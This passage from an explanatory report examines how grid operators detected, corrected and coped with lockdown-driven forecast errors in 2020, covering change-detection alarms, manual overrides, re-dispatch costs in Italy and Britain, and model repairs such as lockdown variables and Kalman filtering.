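Lowering the threshold to 1,600 MW moves the alarm up to day 5 but causes more false alarms. The usual measure of this tradeoff is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. SAS writes in its software documentation that it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. If daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lower threshold gives a false alarm about every 340 days and catches a lasting 400 MW shift after about 8 days on average. At 2,000 MW, false alarms come about every 930 days and detection takes about 10 days. The lower threshold is better for an operator that can check alarms with little effort. If each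 alarm sets off an expensive response, the higher threshold may be worth the two-day delay.

Real forecast errors tend to persist, so a forecast that was too high yesterday is likely to be too high today, even in ordinary times. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, simulated an alarm that ignores this persistence. With strongly persistent errors, it gave a false alarm after 75 days on average. An alarm that allowed for persistence, using the same threshold, ran for an average of at least 1,813 days before a false alarm.

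Allowing for persistence makes detection slower. Nikseresht calculated the delay for an alarm that averages at least five years between false alarms. If the shift equals one standard deviation of the day's unpredictable error, detection takes about 16 days without persistence, 67 with moderate persistence and 350 with strong persistence. For a shift twice as large, the delays are 4, 8 and 14 days.

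He then ran such an alarm on PJM's historical data. It went off on April 5, 2020, and estimated that the change had begun on March 9 and was −3,890 MW, about 4% of PJM's average load. PJM's staff had begun lowering their forecasts by March 16, almost three weeks earlier, so following the news was a faster way to notice the change. The test also used actual temperatures, whereas an alarm in daily use would have to rely on weather forecasts.

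The alarm did not improve the forecasts either. Average percentage error was 2.13% with it and 2.12% without it, because the model was already using its recent errors to correct its forecasts. That correction also makes a shift harder to detect, since the errors shrink as the model adjusts. Nikseresht thinks the alarm is useful because operators can see from it when demand shifted and by how much. In New England, 8 of the 11 alarms over nine test years fell within days of a documented event, mostly storms.

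The detection delay also depends on where the sum starts. Some versions add up every error since monitoring began, so months of ordinary errors can dilute a recent shift. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, add the errors backward from the latest and report a much shorter delay.

### Dating the change afterwards

Change-point analysis searches a finished record for the dates when its pattern changed. Narajewski and Ziel fitted a model of normal load to data from 2016 onwards, then let it include lasting changes in the overall level, in particular hours of the day, or in particular hours of the week. A statistical penalty removed changes that the data did not support. They simulated load 10,000 times with the remaining changes and again without them, and took the difference between the averages as the lockdown's effect.

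The study separates a change in the level of load from a change in its pattern. In Germany, load fell but its weekly pattern barely changed, while in Italy, France, Spain and Poland the morning peak flattened as well. The researchers supplied the approximate date themselves by allowing changes only after March 1, 2020, so the study is better evidence about the size and form of the change than about whether a computer could have found it unaided.

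Without such a restriction, the method can detect too many change points. For French demand during the 2022 energy crisis, *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) found that more precise techniques detect more of them. The researchers had to rank the change points by size and kept ten.

A search for lasting changes can also miss one. When Nikseresht searched PJM's record from 2017 to 2021, the method returned only a change in May 2019, ten months before the lockdowns. He had set the minimum length of a period at 90 days. According to his own alarm, the lockdown's effect lasted from March 9 to June 2, 2020, which is 85 days, so the minimum may have excluded it.

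### What total load could not show

Attributing the change to its causes was the hardest task, because system operators measure load for whole regions. Speaking about the move from offices to homes, PJM's Chris Pilong told Tomich, "All we see is the net difference."

The net difference can be zero even when electricity use has changed a lot. Suppose homes normally draw 8,000 MW at noon and businesses draw 12,000 MW. If home use rises by 15% and business use falls by 10%, the two changes of 1,200 MW cancel out. Total load stays at 20,000 MW, so an alarm on total load would not sound. But if the businesses reopened while people kept working from home, load would be 1,200 MW above normal.

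Meter data show that such offsets were real. An early version of *Powering Work from Home* used hourly readings from Texas smart meters, which record each customer's use separately, and found that home use rose by 16% during working hours. It also estimated that across the United States in the second quarter of 2020, home use rose by 10%, while commercial use fell by 12% and industrial use by 14%. Cicala's published version in the *Journal of Urban Economics* gives smaller changes, with home use up 7.9%, commercial use down 6.9% and industrial use down 8.0%. The directions are the same in both versions, but the sizes were uncertain even with separate data.

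Operators without meter data could compare regions. Alonge's *Impacts of COVID-19 on NYISO Demand* reported that load had fallen in proportion to each region's share of commercial demand. At noon in the week of March 30, load was 14.3% below normal in New York City but 0.4% above normal on Long Island. Alonge concluded that midday home use had risen and was offsetting part of the commercial decline. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't give the size of either effect.

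Ontario's operator, the IESO, could look directly at smart-meter data, which a central body in the province collects. IESO's *Electricity demand in residential homes during COVID-19* (2020) reported on April 16 that weekday use in homes was up about 5%, and 14% between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., while total demand in the province was down. Chuck Farmer, the IESO's senior director of power system planning, said in a webinar covered by REMI Network that "as our models went sideways" his analysts got access to the smart-meter data and could break down demand. He said this helped them rebuild the models as the economy reopened.

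Frozen models also became less useful with time. By July, ISO New England (2020) was recording loads above its backcast, which it attributed to air conditioning and limited reopening. The frozen model was trained on summers when people spent hot weekdays at work. The gap therefore combined the remaining effect of closed businesses with a changed response to heat, and the backcast couldn't separate them. In early 2021, PJM's *Estimated Impact of COVID-19 on Daily Peak and Energy* (2021) put weekday peaks only about 1% below normal. PJM explained that a weak economy was lowering demand while greater sensitivity to weather was raising it.

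## What did human forecasters correct by hand, and did it help?

On Monday, March 16, 2020, businesses across PJM's region began to shut. PJM would normally have expected about 100,000 MW of load that day. Its staff had no lockdown data from which to measure the effect of the closures, but they cut the forecast to about 94,500 MW. The actual load was about 95,500 MW, according to PJM's account in T&D World.

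Without the cut: 100,000 − 95,500 = +4,500 MW, or 4.7% of actual load
With the cut: 94,500 − 95,500 = −1,000 MW, or −1.0%

The staff subtracted 5,500 MW from the normal figure. This was a manual override, a change that a person makes to a model's output before anyone uses it. Load came in only 4,500 MW below the normal figure, so the override was too large, but it still removed 78% of the error.

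An imprecise override can still help. If a forecast is too high, lowering it brings it closer to the actual load as long as the cut is less than twice the original error. On March 16, the staff's 5,500 MW cut would have improved the forecast at any actual load below 97,250 MW, the midpoint between the original and lowered forecasts.

The override did turn a forecast that was too high into one that was too low, which is usually the more expensive mistake. If under-forecasting cost four times as much per megawatt as over-forecasting, the 1,000 MW under-forecast would have cost almost as much as the 4,500 MW over-forecast. The real ratio was probably smaller that week because spring demand was so low. PJM's peak on March 19 was under 87,000 MW, compared with more than 151,000 MW in July 2019.

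### Choosing the size of the cut

After a few days of lockdown, forecasters could base their corrections on measurements. Mike Knowland's team at ISO New England first forecast what demand would have been without the pandemic, then adjusted it for the changes they had seen over the past days and weeks. A simple version of this for each hour of the day is:

corrected forecast = ordinary forecast × (1 − recent gap)

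The recent gap is the average percentage by which load at that hour has lately fallen below the ordinary forecast. According to Chen and colleagues, PJM's staff similarly used the gap between backcasts and actual load to refine the next forecasts.

Correcting the whole day's forecast by a single percentage would have been wrong at many hours. Bryson (2020) told federal regulators in written testimony, *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President*, that PJM's daily peaks were 8 to 10% below normal for much of April. Total energy use had fallen less, because the usual afternoon dip in demand had become shallower. Suppose a forecaster measured a 9% gap at the peak and applied it to an afternoon hour, lowering that hour's forecast from 80,000 MW to 72,800 MW. If load at that hour was down only 5%, to 76,000 MW, the corrected forecast would be 3,200 MW too low.

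The method also requires the ordinary forecast to keep predicting load as if there were no lockdown. Many of the operators' models kept updating on recent load, so their forecasts gradually came to include the lockdown's effect. Suppose the lockdown removes 5,000 MW from a normal load of 100,000 MW, and after a week the model has adjusted for 3,000 MW of that and forecasts 97,000 MW. A forecaster who still subtracts 5,000 MW will publish 92,000 MW, which is 3,000 MW too low because it counts that part of the drop twice.

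One way to avoid this is to keep the model from learning. RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast* reported that PJM was trying to stop its near-term forecasting algorithm from using the pandemic in its modelling. Yet according to T&D World, PJM had also said it expected its models to start picking up the new trends. Either approach can work, but forecasters have to shrink the manual correction as the model learns, or correct for the whole change for as long as it lasts if the model doesn't learn.

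### Looking for a comparable day

In the first days forecasters had little to measure, so they looked for past days that resembled a lockdown. PJM already had a matching program for this, which PJM (2018) recommended for holidays. It suggests several past days, and the operator picks one.

Both PJM and ISO New England compared the lockdown to a snow day. Schools are closed and many people are at home, so load climbs slowly in the morning and stays higher in the afternoon. The hourly pattern is similar, but a snow day's load includes heating for much colder weather, so a forecaster can't copy it directly. One solution is to copy only the share of the day's energy used in each hour.

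In an invented example, a forecaster expects people to use 2,000,000 megawatt-hours over a lockdown day. On a normal March day, people use 4.5% of the day's energy between 8 and 9 a.m., which would mean an average load of 90,000 MW in that hour. On a snow day, the share is 4.1%, or 82,000 MW. Using the snow-day share lowers the forecast for that hour by 8,000 MW to account for people starting their day later, but the forecaster still has to estimate the day's total from something else.

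In some months of the pandemic, Brazil's operator used Sunday load profiles as the typical days for operational planning, as Chen and colleagues describe. Average load there had fallen abruptly, from 1% above its 2019 level in one week of March to 12% below it in the next. Sundays have an advantage over snow days because one occurs every week, in the same season and under the same restrictions. But factories and shops that stay open in a lockdown may be closed on Sundays. Saturdays were an imperfect match too, as the low French forecasts showed.

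Rob Allerman of Enverus, which sells load forecasts, told Tomich that there were no good analogies for what was happening. The French utility EDF needed experts to correct its models. Obst and colleagues measured an error of about 5% for the uncorrected French model, which indicates how much there was to correct but not how much the experts reduced the error.

### MISO's moving target

A correction based on last week's gap works only if the gap stays about the same, and at MISO it kept changing. J.T. Smith, the director of operations planning, told Tomich in April that each time his team worked out the new normal, something changed again. States in MISO's territory issued stay-at-home orders at different times, and some cities adopted social distancing while others shunned it. Weekday peaks that used to come at 8 a.m. had moved closer to lunchtime, and the evening peaks had disappeared. Blagoy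 Borissov, the forecasting manager, said his team had never seen load change so continuously from one day to the next.

Lockdown orders varied from state to state, which made the effect of each one hard to see in MISO's total load. If a state with 15% of MISO's load shuts down and its load falls by 10%, total load falls by 1.5%. MISO's average day-ahead forecast error in March 2019 was 1.6%. A forecaster watching the total could easily have mistaken the effect of one state's order for ordinary forecast error, or the reverse.

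"Right now, on the way down, we've been overforecasting," Smith said. Any correction based on past gaps between the ordinary forecast and actual load will do this while load is falling. Suppose the gap grows by one percentage point a day. A forecaster preparing Thursday's forecast on Wednesday morning has complete data only through Tuesday. If she uses Tuesday's gap, her correction will be two percentage points too small. With an ordinary forecast of 70,000 MW, the corrected forecast will be 1,400 MW too high. If she averages the five days through Tuesday to smooth out daily noise, the average will equal Sunday's gap, and the forecast will be 2,800 MW too high.

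A forecaster could increase the correction by the amount she expects the gap between forecast and actual load to grow, but that assumes load will keep falling. If load levels off that day, the forecast will be too low. Once load begins to recover, a correction based on past gaps will be too large, which is why Smith was already worried about under-forecasting.

The correction PJM needed changed considerably over two months. On March 16, PJM cut its forecast by 5.5%. Bryson estimated that daily peaks were 8 to 10% below normal in April and 12 to 14% below in the first half of May, after which the gap shrank considerably. If PJM had kept cutting by 5.5%, its peak forecast would have been about 4% too high when demand was down 9%, and almost 9% too high when it was down 13%.

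### The missing side-by-side record

A week after March 16, PJM said in T&D World that its dispatchers had made refinements that "greatly increase" the forecast's accuracy. The figures for March 16 support this, but they are rounded and cover only one day, which PJM chose. PJM didn't say when its staff cut the forecast. A cut made on Sunday would have changed which plants PJM scheduled, while one made on Monday morning, when load was already visibly low, would have been easier to get right but less useful. Chen and colleagues gave the same figures in 2022, but their article isn't independent confirmation because its authors include PJM staff.

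How much the override helped also depends on where the "normal" 100,000 MW came from. On March 26, PJM's Tom Falin showed members that load between March 14 and 24 had regularly been below the five-year average. But PJM said half of those days, including those with the largest dips, had been warmer than usual. If the 100,000 MW was a historical average, the weather inputs alone would have lowered the model's forecast, and the override deserves less credit. If it came from a model that already included the weather forecast, the 4.7% error is the right comparison.

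PJM published another comparison on April 6. It ran a neural network after the fact with March's actual temperatures, and Power Magazine reported that the results differed only slightly from actual load. We can't infer from this how much correction the models needed once the closures began, because about half of March came before them, and a network still learning from recent load would have partly adjusted to lockdown demand by the end of the month.

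The way to measure the value of an override is to keep the model's original forecast, M, next to the final forecast, F, and compare both with the actual load, A:

gain = |M − A| − |F − A|

On March 16 the gain was 4,500 − 1,000 = 3,500 MW. The average gain across all overrides, including those that made the forecast worse, would show whether they helped overall. PJM had the data to calculate this internally, because its models pass their output to the operators, who then modify it. In April 2020, Elizabeth Anastasio presented the neural network's performance to PJM's operating committee (minutes in PJM, 2020), so PJM was examining the model separately from the final forecast.

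The public record is less useful. According to Anastasio, PJM's operators modify the current and next-day forecasts. The forecasts PJM posts therefore probably include those changes, and Brewer's figure of about 3% for forecast error would then reflect the combined work of models and operators. When New England's forecasters revise a forecast during the day, they update the entire 24-hour schedule, so anyone measuring its accuracy has to know which version they have.

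Potomac Economics is a market monitor, an independent body that reviews how wholesale markets perform. Its *2020 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Market* (2021) charts the error in MISO's forecast for the peak hour of every day in 2020. The chart uses the forecast with which MISO checks, after the day-ahead market closes, whether enough plants will run. This is the right forecast for judging the effects of errors, since they can cause MISO to commit too many plants or too few. But the chart doesn't show what the models predicted before anyone changed the forecast, so it doesn't separate the models' errors from the effect of those changes.

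Without such a line, the published errors are only an indirect guide to whether the overrides helped. PJM's average hourly error was 1.44% in January 2020, according to its operations report for that month, and close to 3% in March and April by outside measurements. PJM reported 2.64% in June, 2.04% in September and 1.54% in March 2021. So accuracy took most of a year to return to normal, even though dispatchers corrected the forecasts throughout. In June, the error was higher at peak hours (2.80%) than on average, whereas in January it had been lower.

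These errors show that manual corrections didn't solve the problem, but not that the corrections didn't help. June is harder to forecast than January or March because air conditioning makes load sensitive to small errors in the temperature forecast. Forecasters also intervene most on days when they expect the model to do badly. Suppose a model is off by 1% on ordinary days, without overrides, and would be off by 5% in a lockdown, but overrides reduce that error to 3%. The published record would show a larger error with overrides than without them, even though the overrides had cut the lockdown error by two-fifths.

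Manual overrides can also be compared with a model that corrected itself. Enverus' *What Machine Learning Helps Us Know About Power Demand Destruction During COVID-19* (2020) reports an average error of 3.51% for its own forecast of peak load between March 16 and 27, against 3.80% for the grid operator, apparently California's. Allerman told Tomich that the Enverus model learns each day, so if load at 8 a.m. comes in at 45,000 MW instead of 50,000, it lowers the next forecast. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only 0.29 percentage points over twelve days and was reported by the company that sells the model. Still, the alternative to an override was often a model that was catching up by itself. The gain from overrides on March 16 is therefore likely to be near the top of the range, because the models had nothing to learn from on the first day.

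### When does judgment improve a forecast?

Researchers have studied the same question in businesses that do keep both forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies whose planners adjusted statistical forecasts of product demand. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction.

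Large adjustments help more, probably because people make them when they have important information that the model lacks, such as the loss of a big customer. Small adjustments are more often reactions to noise. On this evidence, the March 16 cut was the kind of override most likely to work, because it was large and downward, and the staff had a specific reason for it that was missing from the models' inputs.

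The finding about direction may not carry over to electricity. Fildes and colleagues attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism, and a company has reasons to hope for high sales. Grid operators mainly fear shortages, which gives their staff a different reason to forecast too high and would lead them to cut forecasts too little in a lockdown. MISO's over-forecasting fits this explanation, but the delay in measuring the gap would explain it equally well, and PJM cut too much on March 16.

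More recent work on automated forecasts also suggests that the direction of a change matters. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners at a large European retailer who could change a machine-learning system's forecasts. Large upward changes were common and generally inaccurate, while large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate.

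How people use the model's forecast also matters. *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (Goodwin and Fildes, 1999) describes an experiment in which participants forecast sales that promotions occasionally disrupted. They tended to change the statistical forecast in normal periods, when it was reliable, and to ignore it during promotions, when it would have been a good starting point to adjust from. ISO New England's procedure guards against the second mistake by making the forecaster start with the ordinary forecast and then account for the difference.

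Human judgment improves a forecast less once an event has happened many times. In *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2013) found that a manufacturer's experts could improve on a basic statistical forecast during promotions, though not consistently. A model that had learned from past promotions had lower errors overall. On March 16, no model could have learned from past lockdowns, so a person who had read the news had an advantage. By late April, there were weeks of lockdown load to learn from, and the research gives much less reason to expect that a dispatcher's small daily changes to a model that had already adapted would help.

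## What kept supply secure while the forecasts were wrong?

Manual corrections left sizeable errors in the day-ahead forecasts, but operators also use later forecasts. Suppose the day-ahead forecast is 4,000 MW too high and the forecast for the next hour is 800 MW too high. Operators will have turned plants down by 3,200 MW before that hour starts, so their reserves have to cover only the remaining 800 MW. Great Britain's final forecast comes 75 minutes ahead, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain*. In Italy, the operator can change plants' schedules several times after the day-ahead market closes, and then every 15 minutes.

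When a forecast is too high, the reserve that matters is downward reserve: plants that can quickly cut their output. Low demand shrinks it. Nuclear plants, wind farms and solar panels keep running, while many of the gas and coal plants that operators normally turn down are no longer on. Those that remain can't go below a minimum output without shutting off. In an invented example:

Ordinary spring day: 12,000 MW running − 7,000 MW minimum = 5,000 MW that operators can cut
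Lockdown day: 5,000 MW running − 4,000 MW minimum = 1,000 MW that operators can cut

A forecast that is 2,000 MW too high causes no trouble on the ordinary day, but on the lockdown day it leaves operators with another 1,000 MW of surplus to remove by filling storage, cutting imports or switching off wind and solar power.

### Re-dispatch in Italy

Italy's day-ahead market sets output for large zones without accounting for the limits of the network inside them. Terna, the grid operator, then pays some plants to produce more and has others produce less, until the grid can carry the power safely. This is called re-dispatch, and it was routine before the pandemic. Graf and colleagues report that from 2017 to 2019, Terna raised output by an average of 16 million megawatt-hours a year and lowered it by 19 million.

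In March 2020, the volumes Terna dispatched were 59% higher than a year earlier, according to Chen and colleagues. Upward changes rose by 31% and downward changes by 113%, which implies that downward changes grew from about a third of the total to nearly half. In April, the year-on-year increases were 52% for upward changes and 125% for downward changes.

Forecast errors explain only part of the extra re-dispatch, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to reserves, voltage control and the management of pumped storage. Renewables and imports covered so much of the reduced demand that the market left too few conventional plants running to provide reserves and control voltage, so Terna had to start more of them. If it starts a 400 MW gas plant, it has to cut 400 MW elsewhere, which adds up to 800 MW of re-dispatch even when the load forecast is exact.

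In April, the surplus in southern Italy reached about 2,000 MW. Terna used pumped storage heavily, pumping water uphill during the day and releasing it through turbines as demand climbed in the evening. It also reduced imports in many critical hours. Its last resort was curtailment, which means ordering renewable plants to produce less than they could. In California, solar curtailment tripled in the second half of March.

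Low demand also pushed voltages too high, because lightly loaded transmission lines raise voltage. Operators in the United States, Europe, Australia and Brazil switched off capacitors, which raise voltage, and switched on reactors, which lower it. Some took lines out of service during the hours of lowest load. Operators can make these changes in response to measured voltages, so the changes work even when the load forecast is wrong.

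### What Italy paid

Re-dispatch cost Italy an average of €395,000 an hour during the strict lockdown, 73% more than in the same season of 2017–2019. The extra cost comes to about €200 million:

Earlier years: 395,000 / 1.73 ≈ €228,000 an hour
Extra cost: 395,000 − 228,000 = €167,000 an hour
Over 50 days: 167,000 × 1,200 hours ≈ €200 million

Graf and colleagues trained a neural network on 2017–2019 data to predict this cost from grid conditions, including both forecast and actual demand. It predicted a rise of only 26% during the lockdown, which left €129 million unexplained. Like the load models, the network had learned a relation that no longer held.

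The researchers attributed much of the unexplained cost to market power. When few plants are running, the operator may need one particular plant to support the local grid, and its owner can charge a high price. They acknowledge that additional safety constraints may also have raised costs. One of the three researchers worked for Terna, which buys from these plants, but a separate group found a similar gap. Colelli, Witkop and colleagues (2021) report in *Power systems’ performance under high renewables’ penetration rates* that Italy's balancing and related services cost €210 million during one phase of the lockdown, compared with the €135 million their model predicted. They also could not separate the effect of market power from that of safety constraints.

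Italian consumers still came out ahead, though by less than the market price suggests. Day-ahead prices fell by 45%, while re-dispatch rose from 18% of the day-ahead price to 71%. For a price that starts at €50 per megawatt-hour:

Before: 50 + 9 = €59
Lockdown: 27.50 + 19.50 = €47

The combined cost fell by about 20%. Cheaper oil and gas helped, by lowering what plants spent on fuel.

### Great Britain's surplus

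National Grid ESO, Britain's system operator at the time, watched demand in other European countries before the British lockdown began. It estimated that demand could fall to 80% of the expected level, and at times it did, according to National Grid ESO's *2020-21 Mid Year Report Evidence Chapters* (2020). The estimate was far less detailed than an hourly forecast, but it was enough for the operator to see that its existing tools might not be sufficient.

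Demand reached a record low of 13,400 MW on June 28. The market had roughly matched generation to demand that day, yet the operator still had to rearrange much of the supply:

- It started about 3,000 MW of gas and biomass plants to control voltage and add inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency.
- It reduced exports to the Continent by about 1,000 MW. If a heavily loaded cable had failed, the frequency could have changed fast enough to trip the protective switches on small generators.
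- It turned down about 3,500 MW of wind power to make room.

By comparison, the operator's day-ahead demand forecast was off by an average of 544 MW between April and September. Most of the work on June 28 would have been necessary even with a perfect forecast.

Many small wind and solar sites were outside the Balancing Mechanism, the market through which the operator adjusts output close to real time. Within a few weeks, it set up a service called Optional Downward Flexibility Management (ODFM), which paid such sites to switch off and paid some customers to use more power. Providers registered 4,770 MW of generation. The operator used the service on five days:

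| Date (2020) | Capacity paid for (MW) | Largest expected effect (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | 411 | 238 |
| May 23 | 2,633 | 1,920 |
| May 24 | 1,610 | 855 |
| May 25 | 1,578 | 1,048 |
| July 5 | 3,177 | 2,194 |

The expected effect was smaller than the capacity because wind and solar sites seldom run at full output.

ODFM still depended on forecasts. The operator had to choose the volume at least a day ahead and couldn't reduce it if demand turned out higher than expected, so it added a safety margin for forecast errors. A later internal study found a margin of 1,000 MW reasonable for decisions made about 48 hours ahead, and suggested that 500 MW might be enough at 24 hours. Versmissen, Dodd and Semenyuk (2021), consultants whom the operator hired to review its spending, concluded that without ODFM the operator would probably have had to issue emergency instructions on some of those days.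 They also recommended adding a service that the operator could use closer to real time.

The operator made two other kinds of agreement to increase its downward reserve. It paid EDF to run the Sizewell B nuclear plant at reduced output, which also reduced the largest sudden loss of generation the grid might face. Other plants agreed to lower their minimum output when asked. In the lockdown example above, cutting the minimum from 4,000 to 3,500 MW would increase the downward reserve from 1,000 to 1,500 MW.

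In addition to these paid measures, the operator had an emergency power. From May 7, it could order local network companies to disconnect small generators as a last resort, under a decision by the energy regulator Ofgem, *Grid Code GC0143* (2020). The operator did not use this power in 2020, according to New Power's *NGESO wins ‘last resort’ right to switch off embedded generation*. The temporary rule was due to expire that October, and Ofgem later approved a permanent version, under which generators get no compensation. ODFM was available only in the summers of 2020 and 2021.

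Balancing the British grid cost £803.3 million from April to September 2020. The monthly benchmarks for that period, based on the trend of earlier years, add up to £469.0 million. May alone cost £159.0 million against a benchmark of £48.2 million. Versmissen and colleagues attribute the excess only partly to the pandemic, and also point to high wind output and maintenance on lines that were already short of capacity. Low demand more directly affects the cost of guarding against rapid frequency changes, which doubled from £139 million in 2019 to £279 million in 2020. Centrica (2020), an energy company that takes part in this market, agreed that the operator had managed the low demand successfully but asked it to disclose more about what had driven the spending.

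The operator reported no breaches of its voltage or frequency limits in those six months. University of Edinburgh researchers found that the frequency stayed closer to its 50-hertz target in the first lockdown week than three weeks earlier. Keeping it steady took a much larger volume of balancing actions than in any other week of 2019 or 2020. Israel's grid, which has no connections to its neighbours, was less steady. *Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Energy Systems and Electric Power Grids* (2021) reports that the total duration of large frequency deviations there rose during the first lockdown and returned to normal afterwards.

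### Keeping the control rooms staffed

All these measures needed trained operators, who work close together and are hard to replace. PJM turned its training simulator into a third control room, so that any one of the three could run the whole system if the others had to close. It also isolated a group of dispatchers for 11 weeks in 2020, and again from December 2020 to March 2021, so that a full shift would be available if the virus spread among the rest.

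Other operators split their staff into teams that never met. In Western Australia, day and night crews worked from different control rooms after the operator upgraded its backup site. Some European operators asked staff to limit their contacts to their families, and others had staff live in the control room. Brazil's operator trained its staff to cope with stress and absent colleagues. National Grid ESO brought experienced people back to the control room from other projects, some of which then ran late.

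It is hard to say how much these precautions contributed, because nobody knows how many operators would have fallen ill without them. Chen and colleagues concede that the preparations may look excessive in hindsight. But a spare control room is insurance, so it can be worth having even if it is never needed.

### A fall with a known start time

India's operators faced a much faster change, but they knew when it would come. The prime minister asked people to switch off their lights for nine minutes at 9 p.m. on April 5, 2020, as a gesture of solidarity. Demand fell by 32,000 MW and then rose again. The drop was seven times the gap between normal and actual load at PJM on March 16.

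The operators reported that their planning worked. They prepared hydroelectric and gas plants to cut output quickly and raise it again when the lights came back on. They adjusted generators to respond more strongly to changes in frequency, and arranged for wind farms to disconnect automatically if the frequency rose too high. They also switched lines to control the voltage.

Nobody could know exactly how many households would take part, but the operators didn't need a precise forecast as long as they had enough fast-responding plants ready. They could prepare those plants because they knew the exact time. PJM and MISO had no set time to prepare for in March, because offices and shops closed through thousands of separate decisions spread over days.

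### How much was luck?

Operators expect forecasts to be wrong and plants to fail, so they had reserves, re-dispatch, pumped storage and voltage equipment before the pandemic. These worked in 2020 largely because they were designed for such problems, but operators were also lucky that load came in below the forecasts. That left them with too many plants, which usually costs less than having too few.

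The season also helped to prevent shortages. PJM's uncorrected forecast for March 16 was 4.7% too high. A forecast that was 4.7% too low at the July 2019 peak would have left PJM about 7,100 MW short, when far fewer plants were idle. California did not have spring's spare capacity when it ran short of power in August 2020. Weather forecast errors also did less harm, because demand is less sensitive to temperature in spring than in midwinter or midsummer, as *The Immediate Impacts of COVID-19 on European Electricity Systems* (2020) describes.

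Spring was a bad time, however, for operators with too much power. Demand was already low, and one of Britain's warmest springs on record reduced it further. British solar output set a record on April 20. If the lockdown had come in January, heating and lighting would have used more of the output from plants that could not easily turn down.

Britain was also fortunate that demand did not reach its lowest point until June. The lockdown began on March 23, the emergency power took effect on May 7, and the operator first used ODFM on May 10, nearly seven weeks into the lockdown. If demand had fallen that low in the first week, neither measure would have been ready.

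## How were the models repaired, and which repairs worked best?

The most effective repairs let a model adapt quickly when behaviour changed, while keeping most of what it had learned from earlier years. Combining several such models usually reduced the error a little further. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' tests, because few operators published errors for both repaired and unrepaired models.

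### Repairs in live use

The simplest repair was to give the model the input it lacked. On April 13, 2020, Itron's *Latest Trends in Estimated Load Impacts of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020) advised forecasters to add a lockdown variable. Itron sells forecasting systems, and the post's author, Frank Monforte, wrote load models that CAISO, NYISO, ERCOT and several other operators use. In simplified form, the repaired model reads:

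load = ordinary terms + δ × E

E is 0 before the lockdown and 1 once the lockdown has taken full effect. Itron suggested raising E gradually, for example from 0.2 on March 15 to 1.0 on March 19. If δ is −8,000 MW, the model lowers its forecast by 1,600 MW on the first day and by 8,000 MW from the fifth day on.

The variable works like the holiday flag that forecasting models already had. But the model can estimate δ only from lockdown days, and on March 15 its data contain none. The forecaster would have to guess the value, which amounts to a manual override.

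A single δ also lowers the forecast equally on hot and cold days, and on Mondays and Sundays. Itron therefore recommended letting the effect vary with temperature and weekday once a few more weeks of data were available, but did not include a test of how much this would reduce errors.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, built a separate model for the pandemic. By late June, it was comparing the errors of this "COVID model" with those of its production model for forecasts 30 minutes ahead (Alonge and Edelson, 2020, *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*). It had also run extra rounds of training and was tracking how the weather's effect on load changed through the spring and summer.

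Running two models side by side creates the kind of record that manual overrides lacked. But half-hour-ahead forecasts are a poor test of a lockdown model, as California's figures show.

In June, CAISO (2020) told market participants that its models "could not have anticipated the stay-at-home orders." It had been adjusting them since March, mainly to correct the morning rise and the peaks. The slides for that meeting, CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020), give the improvement over the unadjusted "base model":

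| Forecast | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | 2.17% | 2.82% |
| A few hours ahead | 0.57% | 0.38% |
| Hour ahead | 0.26% | 0.22% |
| 15-minute market | 0.26% | 0.22% |
| 5-minute dispatch | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The day-ahead gain in March was 1.39%, although the statewide order covered only the last 12 days of the month.

CAISO doesn't define these percentages, but they are probably percentage points of MAPE. Its published day-ahead errors were below 3%, so a relative reduction of 2.17% would have lowered them by less than 0.07 points, and CAISO probably wouldn't have presented so small a change. If the figures are percentage points, the base model's error in April would have been below about 5.2%, since the adjusted error was below 3%, and the adjustments removed more than two-fifths of it.

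The figures still need some caution because the slides seem to mix two measures. For utilities in neighbouring states whose load CAISO also forecasts, the slides list an average April improvement of 0.16% and a range of 1.1 to 4.4% for individual utilities, which would be impossible if both used the same measure.

Repairing a model helps less at short horizons because a short-term forecast starts from the load just measured. Suppose the base model predicts 25,000 MW at 9:00 and 25,100 MW at 9:05, but actual load is 23,500 MW and then 23,590 MW. The model's 9:05 prediction is 1,510 MW too high, but adding its predicted 100 MW rise to the load measured at 9:00 gives 23,600 MW, which is only 10 MW too high.

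Day-ahead error at 9:05 = 25,100 − 23,590 = 1,510 MW
Five-minute forecast = 23,500 + (25,100 − 25,000) = 23,600 MW
Five-minute error = 23,600 − 23,590 = 10 MW

The five-minute forecast needs only the change in demand that the base model predicts, which is nearly right even though the predicted level is far off. A perfect lockdown model would remove 1,510 MW of error from the day-ahead forecast but only 10 MW from the five-minute forecast. Lockdown repairs therefore mattered most for deciding, the day before, which plants to start.

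The repairs could not fix errors in the weather forecast. On May 28, coastal California was at least five degrees cooler than expected, and CAISO's peak demand forecast was much too high.

### Adapting the French model

The most detailed comparison of repairs is the French study by Obst and colleagues, which tested them on historical data up to June 7, 2020. Their starting point was the additive model described earlier, which sums separate effects for the calendar, past load and temperature. A few days of lockdown data are far too little to re-estimate all those curves. The researchers therefore froze the shape of each effect and let only its size change:

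load = θ₀ + θ₁ × effect 1 + θ₂ × effect 2 + … + noise

That leaves ten multipliers, the θs, for each half-hour of the day. To update them, the researchers used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time and that can only be observed with noise. It rests on two assumptions:

load today = θ today × effects today + noise with variance σ²
θ tomorrow = θ today + a random change with variance Q

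The filter stores an estimate of θ and a variance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. With a single multiplier and a single effect x, each day has four steps:

1. Forecast = θ × x
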